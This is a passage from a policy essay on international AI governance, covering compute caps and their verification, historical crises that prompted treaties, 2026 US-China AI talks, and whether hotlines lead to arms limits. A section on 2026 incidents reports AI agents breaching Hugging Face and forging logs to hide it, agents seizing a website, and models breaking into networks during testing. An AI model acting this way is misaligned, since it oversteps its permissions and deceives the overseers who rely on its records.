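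The superintelligence proposal responds by restricting research into better methods. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and it would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Without such a restriction, the limit would eventually fall to the level of ordinary computers. Even with the restriction, a single new idea could undermine the agreement. The transformer alone improved efficiency about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of progress at the average rate.

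### A different unit

Another response is to measure the model instead of the computation used to train it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score means better predictions. Unlike a count of operations, it would reflect a better method as soon as a developer used it.

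But perplexity describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text but before developers train it further to reason and carry out tasks. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared published models that had the same perplexity but came out at different times. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as those of the best published models. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do, especially if a cap pushed all the effort into later training. Developers could therefore respond to a perplexity cap by doing more later training, much as the parties to SALT I responded to its limits by adding warheads.

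### Checking a compute cap

The stricter the limit, the easier it is to hide a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably spot data centers with about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has coolers like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 of the chips fit in a shipping container.

The table shows how long each site would take to reach a limit, assuming that the chips achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed.

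| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | Under 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Under 10 months |

Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10²⁶, but a developer could break a limit of 10²⁴ within weeks at a site too small to identify by satellite. To enforce the lower limit, governments would have to know where nearly all the chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could track new chips, because so few companies make them. Existing chips are harder to track. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far, public information links 15.7 million to an owner. Many of the rest are probably traceable, but roughly a million could remain unaccounted for.

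Finding the chips is only part of the job, since inspectors also need to know what they are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to find out, which they call layers:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
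- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They assume that a government may be determined to cheat, and that inspectors must not be able to steal models, data or code. They consider only projects using thousands of chips for several months, so a limit of 10²⁴ would already cover projects too small for their methods.

The paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and concludes that each of the six layers could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance. The layers are largely independent, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. For example, if each layer had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, the six together would have an 88 percent chance.

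For now, though, the first three layers are mostly proposals, and a determined state could probably get around them. Governments could start using the other three soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. They are also less independent than they look, because a small, loyal staff could defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews. Baker and colleagues add that confirming a training run stayed below a limit does not show the limit was low enough to be safe.

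### How long a limit can hold

Even perfect counting would not make a cap last forever. In Gan's model of a US-Chinese pause, cooperation breaks down after 18.9 months despite several favorable assumptions. Gan assumes that both countries stop research that would make AI models more capable, that inspectors never make a false accusation, and that a country that catches the other cheating can restart its own program immediately. The model also includes the money spent on monitoring but not the harm from exposed secrets.

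In that model, a 32 percent chance that inspectors catch a secret restart in time is enough to deter a government that weighs its expected gains and losses, because it would lose the benefits of the agreement if caught. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, which may be more risk than its rival would tolerate.

The result is sensitive to how quickly each side can respond and how evenly matched they are. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation lasts only 10.9 months. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring. A verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research extends cooperation to 25.5 months, because it makes the pause more valuable to both sides.

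The numbers are illustrative, but any cap that restricts training while letting countries buy unlimited chips has a problem, because each new chip makes a later violation faster. The Washington treaty limited the whole battleship fleet as well as the size of each ship. A compute agreement could similarly limit the growth of each country's stock of chips, which would give the other side more time to react. But the chips also serve ordinary customers, so this limit would cost the economy far more than the limit on battleships did.

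## Crises and near-misses as triggers

Governments that refuse the burdens of an international AI agreement today might accept them after a disaster. People who work on AI policy sometimes hope for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to change minds but small enough to recover from.

The hope that an accident will lead to limits on AI assumes that a shock can make a previously impossible agreement possible. If so, today's opposition to limits could disappear within weeks of an accident. But a shock may only speed up an agreement that governments had already drafted and would probably have reached anyway. In that case, governments will probably adopt whatever is closest to ready, which for AI means hotlines and incident notices.

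### How a shock could lead to an agreement

A shock can show officials that a risk is larger than they thought. Before the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, British rules set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, and the top category began at 10,000 tons. The *Titanic*, at 46,000 tons, carried more boats than the rules required, but they had room for only about half of the 2,200 people on board.

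A hypothetical example shows how much one event can change an estimate. Suppose officials see a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous enough to cause a serious incident every two years on average, and a 90 percent chance that such incidents happen only once every 20 years on average. If an incident happens this year, they should raise the 10 percent to about 53 percent. Another incident next year would raise it to about 92 percent. Officials who never hear about the incidents have no reason to change their estimates.

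Public pressure can force a government to act even if its officials have learned nothing new. Leaders can also become frightened themselves, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in October 1962. A shock can also create a deadline, because everyone involved knows that attention will fade. Less than a month after Chernobyl, the IAEA's board called for experts to draft two conventions, and governments met that September to adopt them.

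### Eight shocks and what followed

| Shock | What followed | Time taken | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, April 1912 | Convention on safety at sea, January 1914 | 21 months | National rules on lifeboats and radio |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963; partial test ban, August 1963 | 8 and 9 months | A Western draft of the test ban |
| Indian nuclear test, May 1974 | Suppliers' meetings in 1975; published guidelines in 1978 | Almost 4 years to the guidelines | Talks among exporters since 1971 |
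| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance, September 1986 | 5 months | Nonbinding IAEA guidelines |
| SARS, global alert in March 2003 | Revised health regulations, May 2005 | 26 months | A revision under way since 1995 |
| War scare, autumn 1983 | Fax link added to the hotline, July 1984 | 8 months | An American proposal from before the scare |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Agreement on a joint warning center, June 2000 | Over 5 years | Little |
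| COVID-19, emergency declared in January 2020 | Pandemic agreement, May 2025 | Over 5 years | The 2005 health regulations |

The test ban is some of the best evidence for the strong claim. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a treaty that would ban every nuclear test except those underground. The Soviet Union rejected it, but signed a very similar text a year later. By then, Khrushchev's quarrel with China, which opposed the treaty, had also become public, so he had less to lose by angering Beijing. Fear of war may have helped the two governments agree to ban the tests they could detect from a distance, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union to admit inspectors.

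The other early cases also suggest that a shock can strengthen efforts already under way. Nuclear exporters had been working on a common list before India's test, but France had stayed out because it had not joined the NPT. After the test, France came to the London meetings. Governments had been content with voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents until Chernobyl, after which they turned much of the same material into treaties. SARS sped up a slow revision of the health regulations, and China's early silence about the disease strengthened the case for letting WHO act on unofficial reports.

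An agreement that follows a shock may still have little effect. The sinking of the Titanic led to a maritime safety convention in 1914, but the First World War began before it could enter into force, and governments did not replace it until 1929. The North Atlantic ice patrol it provided for went ahead anyway.

### Near-misses that changed little

In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Later that month, a Soviet warning satellite detected what appeared to be five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this a false alarm. In November, NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, although historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders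 feared an attack.

No arms agreement followed the Able Archer scare of November 1983. The Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks that month, when new American missiles arrived in West Germany. The scare may have had a slower effect on President Reagan, who later wrote of his surprise that Soviet officials feared an American first strike. He adopted a more conciliatory tone in January 1984. But the treaty on intermediate-range missiles came only in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power, and Gorbachev probably did more to bring it about than the scare did.

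In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar crews. The obvious remedy was for American and Russian officers to watch warning data together, so that each side could quickly correct the other's mistakes. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a center in Moscow for this purpose, but they could not settle who would pay taxes on the equipment or who would be liable for accidents, and the center never opened.

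The United States and Russia had already shown that the idea could work. In December 1999, officials worried that the date change to 2000 would make warning computers fail, so Russian officers joined American ones at a base in Colorado for a few weeks. Nothing had gone wrong yet, but a deadline that nobody could move led to more cooperation than the 1995 near-miss had.

COVID-19 killed millions of people, so hardly any government could have missed the danger. WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and they missed their first deadline, in May 2024. The United States left the talks in January 2025. The others adopted the agreement that May, but they left the hardest question, what countries should get in return for sharing virus samples, to an annex. The agreement could not open for signature until they adopted the annex, due in May 2026, and it then needed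 60 ratifications. Even on that schedule, more than six years would pass between the outbreak and any binding rules.

### Why some shocks produced more than others

A ready draft seems to help, but it is not enough. In 1983 both superpowers had made detailed missile proposals, and the scare did not bring the proposals closer together.

A crisis is also more likely to lead to an agreement when the public can see the harm. The public did not learn about Petrov's false alarm until the 1990s, and the details of Able Archer stayed secret for years, so neither event could produce much public pressure at the time. But even after enormous visible harm, an agreement can take years, as it did after COVID-19.

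Whether countries share the blame for a crisis is a poor predictor of whether they will reach an agreement. The Soviet Union was plainly responsible for Chernobyl, and India for its 1974 nuclear test, yet agreements followed both. It may matter more whether the new rules punish the country at fault. The 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents placed the same duties on every party, which made them easier for Soviet officials to accept. In the pandemic talks, by contrast, poorer countries wanted firm commitments on vaccines from the rich countries they accused of hoarding them.

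The effect of a crisis depends most on how much the proposed agreement would require of governments. After Chernobyl, governments took five months to agree to notify and help each other in a nuclear accident, but eight years to conclude a convention on the safety of nuclear plants. That convention relies on review by other governments instead of inspections. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed that the convention require upgrades to existing reactors. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

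Eight cases are too few to separate these factors, and the crises that led to agreements are famous partly for that reason. Still, crises seem to favor modest agreements, which negotiators can write while leaders are still paying attention and governments can accept without giving up much. Part of the advantage is that modest agreements need less preparation. An agreement that depends on inspections could also be quick to sign, but only if someone had already worked out how to do the inspections.

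### The AI incidents of 2026

The US-Chinese talks of September 2026 followed several months of alarming news about AI. That spring, a new Anthropic model called Mythos exposed serious security flaws in widely used software, and banks rushed to fix them, as Lawder reported for Reuters. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* calls Mythos an apparent "gamechanger" for the Trump administration, which began considering government reviews of new models before release.

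Nearly 700 OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face's systems in July and forged logs to hide what they had done, according to Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. Agents built on OpenAI's models had also taken over a German website that spring. Anthropic disclosed that its software had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

Another incident was closer to the near-misses of the Cold War. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN published the story on September 18, two days before Bessent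 proposed the incident channel. The timing suggests a possible link, but Biddle does not make one. The channel might not have helped, since the Americans did not know they were acting on an error.

Officials gave broader reasons for talking. In May, Bessent said the aim was to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. He also said he doubted there would be talks if China were ahead in AI, according to Lawder. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that by September he wanted to avoid "shared risks" and a split between the two countries' systems. After proposing the channel, he stressed the value of "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. In November he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

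China's internet regulator publicly warned in late summer of "extreme AI loss of control risks", Chen reports. But a few weeks later the foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering" and rejected American companies' calls to slow down. Neither government cited a particular incident in these statements as its reason for talking.

### Fear of AI or calmer relations

The two governments may have wanted an AI agreement mainly to improve relations. Chen's sources said that Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major deliverable of the September summit. Wu reports that the incident channel came with progress on tariffs, coal purchases and military communication, and with a two-month extension of the trade truce. The truce would otherwise have ended on November 10. An AI channel that restricts nobody would be a convenient addition to such a package.

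The order of events supports this explanation. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to start the AI talks, so the July breach cannot have caused them. By July 21 officials were already planning to meet in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Mythos and a wider concern about AI within the US administration both came early enough to have influenced the May decision. The administration was already monitoring risks from misuse to runaway systems in April, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. But the two governments had held no official AI talks for two years, even as AI advanced a great deal, and resumed them only when their leaders began a series of summits.

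The incidents also created little support for restraint. At a G20 meeting in early September, days after OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach in detail, China joined the United States in signing principles that discourage new rules for AI. On the day of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

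The incidents do help explain what the two sides talked about. In May they discussed best practices for keeping models from criminals and terrorists. By early September the American proposals included asking AI companies in both countries to share information about cyberattacks, and by the end of the month the governments had agreed to tell each other about incidents. The breaches had made that subject hard to avoid. Most likely, better relations produced the talks and the incidents shaped their agenda, which is closer to the weak claim than to the strong one.

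How the channel develops will better show whether fear of AI is driving it. If so, the two governments should settle on a threshold and a contact office even if they quarrel over trade. If the channel depends on good relations, it will probably stall when relations worsen. Relations were already under some strain the week of the Shenzhen summit in November, when the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers. Trump and Xi still reached their understanding on military AI, and they were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne.

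AI incidents can also push rivals apart, as the shooting down of the Korean airliner did in 1983. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes how China and the United States have each begun treating the other's AI products as a security threat. For example, a Chinese vulnerability database reported a back door in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Yet the Hugging Face breach led to some unplanned cooperation. The company tried to use American models in its defense, but their safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

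### Leicht's argument for waiting

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that agreements made before political incentives shift will almost always fail. The United States can regulate its own developers and needs little from other countries on AI safety. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to expose its models to outside inspectors. Smaller countries have too little leverage to push them.

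Leicht adds that governments disagree about how important AI is and will change their minds during any long negotiation. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a minor subject. When AI became a major political issue, heads of government reopened compromises their officials had already made, and the law nearly failed. A treaty that takes years to negotiate could run into the same problem several times.

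Leicht expects narrow agreements that respond to particular events, such as an AI-assisted pathogen, a ruinously expensive race or a hostile government acquiring a dangerous system. The main precedents are the 1922 naval treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The naval treaty became possible when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships.

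Neither the naval agreement nor the Iran deal required a sudden disaster. The costs of the naval race had built up over years, and Iran had not built a bomb. These cases show that incentives matter, but not that negotiators should wait for a crisis. Leicht counts the Iran deal as reactive because the danger of nuclear weapons was already well known. By that standard the NPT was reactive too, although most of its members agreed to forgo weapons they had never built. A definition this broad leaves very few preventive agreements that could count against the argument.

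The usual reply is that drafting has to start before a crisis. The experts who wrote the 1986 conventions in a few weeks could draw on guidelines that had taken years to develop. Leicht largely agrees and wants policy researchers to keep short, flexible proposals ready, so that tired leaders at an emergency summit can adopt one part without the rest. Leicht cites the 1919 Versailles peace conference as a warning of what can happen when angry politicians ignore their experts.

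Some of this preparation predated the September talks. *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, describes proposals by an American and a Chinese scholar for a military hotline and for limits on AI near nuclear command systems. The scholars published the proposals shortly before the governments met, after taking part in an unofficial dialogue that had run since 2019. Xiao had suggested starting with emergency contact points in each government.

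But an agreement's text is the easy part to prepare. A cap on compute also needs a record of who owns the chips and a trusted way to check how the chips are being used, and no summit could produce either overnight. If governments have prepared only hotlines and notices when a crisis comes, they will probably agree only to those, even if leaders are briefly willing to accept much more.

### When the first accident may be the last

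Waiting for a crisis to prompt an agreement is reasonable only if the first serious one leaves time to respond. About 1,500 people died when the *Titanic* sank, and other ships kept sailing under better rules. An AI system that escaped human control, or helped someone release an engineered virus, might do damage that no later agreement could repair.

Suppose governments need three serious accidents before they accept strong limits, and each accident has a 10 percent chance of being beyond recovery. The chance of getting through all three is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. If the risk per accident doubles to 20 percent, the chance of getting through all three falls to about 51 percent. These numbers are invented too, and the real risk could be far lower, but it would probably rise as models become more capable, so later accidents could be more dangerous than early ones.

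Near-misses are a safer source of the same information, if governments hear about them. Petrov's false alarm revealed a serious flaw in the Soviet warning system, but American officials could not learn from it because they didn't know it had happened. An incident channel could alert the other side to such events while they are still harmless. Bessent's proposed national security test would leave out many near-misses.

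## Whether modest agreements lead to ambitious ones

An incident channel would be worth more if it also made later limits easier to agree on. People who hope for this often point to the Cold War, when the superpowers seem to have started with a hotline and worked up to destroying missiles. In the essay *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, says the SALT agreements "paved the way" for more comprehensive treaties.

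### The order of nuclear arms control

The main steps did not run neatly from modest to ambitious.

| Date | Agreement or proposal | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | Baruch Plan | Ambitious | Failed within months |
| July 1957 | IAEA | Ambitious in form, weak at first | Gained wider inspections under the NPT |
| November 1958 | Pause in nuclear tests | Ambitious, but with no treaty | Collapsed in September 1961 |
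| June 1963 | Hotline | Modest | Leaders used it in later crises |
| August 1963 | Partial test ban | Ambitious | Testing moved underground |
| July 1968 | NPT | Ambitious for states without the bomb | Most countries joined |
| September 1971 | Accident measures | Modest | Survived later crises |
| May 1972 | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Ambitious in form, though SALT I was shallow | Warhead numbers kept rising |
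| June 1979 | SALT II | Ambitious | The United States never ratified it |
| September 1986 | Stockholm rules on military exercises | Modest | Western inspectors visited Soviet exercises |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | Ambitious | Eliminated a class of missiles |
| May 1988 | Launch notices | Modest | Outlasted several arms treaties |
| July 1991 | START | Ambitious | Deep cuts in long-range weapons |

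The boldest proposal came first, and some modest measures followed more ambitious ones. The hotline opened six years after the IAEA was founded. The superpowers did not promise to announce every long-range missile launch until 1988, after they had agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles.

### The Baruch Plan

American officials considered a gradual approach to atomic control at the start. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, proposed three stages. A UN agency would first spread scientific information, then the UN would set up inspections, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this as the first proposal with such stages.

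The plan that the financier Bernard Baruch took to the UN in June 1946 was much harsher. It kept a version of the international atomic authority recommended by Oppenheimer's group, but it removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States would have learned Soviet secrets before giving up much of its own, and could then have walked away. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium supplies and its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

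The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It would have required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of its taking effect, when only the United States had any. In December the Baruch Plan won ten votes at the UN, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other, many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years, and Soviet leaders saw foreign inspectors as a serious threat. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. A modest proposal might have failed too, so the episode doesn't show that opening with a bold one was the mistake.

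One problem with any staged plan is that each stage can help one side more than the other. If the first stage toward a compute cap were a register of AI chips, China would have to reveal how many restricted chips it had obtained. The United States could use the list to tighten its export controls and then refuse the cap. Knowing this, China might reject the register even if it would have accepted the register and the cap together.

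The Baruch Plan failed, but the work behind this ambitious proposal helped shape a weaker institution, the IAEA. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had called for inspections that would give early warning if someone diverted nuclear material, and this idea later became part of the IAEA's safeguards, according to a text by Rosenthal and Stern excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

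Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) cites the history as evidence that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a monopoly. That is probably right, but the feasible measures came late and did not address the main danger, the growth of nuclear arsenals. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, two years after the IAEA opened.

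### The moratorium and the test ban

In the fall of 1958, as formal talks on a test ban began, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the pause but would give notice before testing again. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, with almost no warning, and carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test.

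The collapse made American leaders less willing to rely on informal restraint. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

The test ban of August 1963 succeeded because negotiators removed the part that needed inspectors. They had begun by seeking a ban on all tests. In 1959 Eisenhower suggested starting with tests in the lower atmosphere, and Khrushchev refused. Two drafts followed in August 1962, one for a partial ban and one for a complete ban with inspections. Khrushchev accepted the partial approach in July 1963, and the negotiators finished in less than two weeks. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from a distance by collecting fallout or using satellites and underwater microphones.

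The hotline cannot have built the trust for the test ban treaty, because it did not start working until August 30, more than three weeks after the treaty was signed. The treaty was also a real prohibition, so it is a poor example of a modest first step.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before signing, and almost 500 times afterwards. The United States carried out about 330 tests of all kinds before the treaty and about 700 after it. The later period was longer, but the yearly average also rose. One reason is that American military leaders would support the treaty only if the government kept up a large program of underground tests, and Kennedy agreed because he needed the Senate's consent.

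### Trust, satellites or parity

Scholars and officials have offered three main explanations for why deeper treaties followed the early agreements. The early agreements may have built trust and negotiating skill. Satellites may have let each side verify limits it could not verify before. Or the two sides may have come to want limits once their arsenals were roughly equal and the cost of adding to them had become a burden.

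If trust and skill were the main cause, relations should have improved as agreements accumulated. They did improve in the early 1970s. A foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study published soon after SALT I, anticipated a second round of talks to limit strategic weapons further. But that round took seven years and produced a treaty the United States never ratified. By late 1983, after 20 years of hotlines, accident measures and arms talks, the United States and the Soviet Union were about as suspicious of each other as they had been before the first test ban.

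The best evidence for the first explanation comes from the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, in which 35 countries promised to announce large military exercises. For the first time, the Soviet Union gave up the right to refuse inspections of military activity on its territory. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and the INF Treaty followed in December with far more intrusive inspections. The experience may have reassured both militaries. However, Gorbachev wanted better relations and lower military spending, which could explain why he accepted both agreements.

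Satellites, which first photographed Soviet territory for the United States in August 1960, help to explain why SALT I limited launchers. They explain less about the INF Treaty and START, which relied heavily on inspectors. American satellites could find Soviet missile bases for years before the Soviet Union agreed to let Americans inside them.

The third explanation fits several agreements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports Boudreaux's argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping further proliferation. Rough equality also made it easier to freeze launchers in 1972. But the arsenals were still roughly equal in 1983, when the talks collapsed. By 1987 the Soviet Union had a new leader and a weaker economy, and these probably mattered more than any change in the balance of weapons.

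Comparisons with other rivals could help separate these explanations. If modest agreements tend to produce ambitious ones, India and Pakistan should have made some progress toward limits. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. In 2005 they also agreed to announce ballistic missile tests. They have kept up these practices through several crises, but they have not agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, and both arsenals have grown.

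Argentina and Brazil are a more encouraging example. Their presidents began visiting each other's sensitive nuclear sites in 1987, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect all their nuclear material. The visits probably helped, but both countries had also recently replaced military governments with civilian ones, and war between them was unlikely.

Records of what officials said in private would be even better evidence. If negotiators accepted a particular inspection because an earlier one had gone well, that would support the first explanation. If they had been ready to accept it anyway and were waiting for a political decision, the third would be more convincing. On present evidence, modest agreements seem to help governments that already want restraint to work out the details, but do much less to make governments want it.

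### Regimes that start broad and soft

Environmental treaties provide more cases than nuclear arms control does. George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom used them in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000) to test a popular theory. According to the theory, a new regime should admit nearly every state, ask little of them at first and decide by consensus, because regular contact will gradually make governments more willing to cooperate. Downs and his coauthors examined whether environmental agreements with this design had grown deeper over time than agreements without it, and found little support for the theory.

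This result is evidence against the hope that a soft global agreement on AI will harden by itself. It is not decisive, because states may choose soft designs for the problems on which they disagree most, and those agreements would deepen slowly even if a soft design helped.

The ozone treaties are the best-known example of a modest agreement that led to a much stronger one. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and exchange information but not to cut any chemical. They had also discussed limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, but could not agree on the method. The United States and several others preferred to ban most spray cans, while the European Community preferred to cap production. In September 1987 the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main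 CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete phaseout and brought the date forward to 1996.

The convention helped by giving governments a forum and a plan for further talks. But two months after they signed it, the science became much more alarming when British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. The prospect of profitable substitutes also changed the politics. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* describes how some companies that had lobbied against the protocol later developed replacements for CFCs. By the early 1990s they wanted stricter rules, which would expand the market for their products.

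The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. The protocol banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, so a company could not escape the rules by moving its factory to a non-member country and selling the chemicals back to members. The protocol has gained 151 parties since it took effect in 1989. Poorer countries also received money and extra time to comply, and scholars disagree about how much of the growth the trade rules caused.

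The same paper tests the wider pattern on 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. It classifies 28 kinds of trade provision as restricting trade and 20 as encouraging it. Agreements with more restrictive provisions tended to gain more amendments and more members. The proposed explanation, which the ozone case also suggests, is that restrictions strengthen businesses that benefit from stricter rules and put businesses in nonmember countries at a disadvantage.

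But the number of amendments measures activity, not whether the problem got smaller. One of the paper's examples of a successful, growing agreement is the whaling convention. Governments have amended it 70 times, and 79 more countries have joined. The history of its quotas shows that a treaty can be very active while the whales disappear. Negotiators may also find it easiest to include trade restrictions where governments already intend to take strong action.

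AI has no obvious counterpart to the CFC substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but a company that gives up a more capable model usually loses customers to a competitor that keeps one. The nearest equivalent may be a business that sells verification, such as a maker of chips that can prove what they have been running. If one country required these chips, the chipmaker would have a reason to lobby for other countries to require them too. As with certification, trade pressure would be of little use between the United States and China.

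If the parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts to chemicals the protocol already controls, and the decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it. This rule would be especially useful for AI, because a compute cap would need similarly quick changes as training methods improved. In an agreement between two countries, however, a two-thirds majority would require both of them, so each would have a veto.

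### A framework convention on AI

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) proposes a framework convention on AI modeled partly on treaties like these. A framework convention states broad duties and sets up regular meetings of its members, who then negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties that make those duties specific. The Council of Europe already has such a convention for AI, but its exceptions for national security and defense leave out much of what worries people about frontier models.

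Villalobos and Maas see two main advantages in a broad convention. It could keep the United States and its allies from forming one regime while China and developing countries form another. It would also let governments postpone detailed rules until they knew more about AI. A detailed treaty might lock in the wrong rules, because multilateral treaties are very hard to amend.

They also acknowledge that the second stage is often slow. The first protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity took effect ten years after the convention did, and the second took 21 years. For the climate convention, the gaps were 11 years for the Kyoto Protocol and 22 for the Paris Agreement. The ozone treaties took effect only about four months apart, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Villalobos and Maas cite a likely reason from the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, which is that governments often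 choose a framework because they are deadlocked over the details, and signing it does not end the deadlock.

In response, they propose a hybrid convention that would include specific, verified duties wherever governments already agree, and a list of protocols that governments must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. It could also make access to markets or to some of AI's benefits depend on compliance. These changes would address several of the weaknesses that Downs and his coauthors found in soft regimes, but they would also make the convention harder to conclude, because a government that will not accept a compute cap may not accept a deadline for negotiating one either.

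Villalobos and Maas are probably too optimistic about how much governments already agree on. They suggest the convention could prohibit highly advanced systems capable of long-range planning, or systems that are easy to misuse. But developers now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and governments have not yet adopted any global red lines. In late 2026, the convention's specific duties would probably have to be narrower, such as reporting incidents and protecting model weights from theft.

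### How long a sequence would take

The argument for starting small holds only if there is time for the later steps. The table applies some past intervals to the US-Chinese incident channel, counting from the announcement in September 2026.

| First step | Later agreement | Interval | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | SALT I, May 1972 | 9 years | 2035 |
| Hotline, June 1963 | INF Treaty, December 1987 | 24½ years | 2051 |
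| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2½ years | 2029 |
| Climate convention, May 1992 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 | 23½ years | 2050 |

These intervals are only a rough guide, since the first agreement in each row did not necessarily cause the second. Cold War governments also spent long periods making no serious effort to agree. Even so, some forecasts of AI allow far less time than the longer intervals.

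The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the forecasters in the update think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a good deal. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If they are right, even a sequence of agreements as fast as the ozone treaties would finish too late to affect how developers build such systems. Governments would have to agree on serious limits almost immediately or try to control the technology once it existed.

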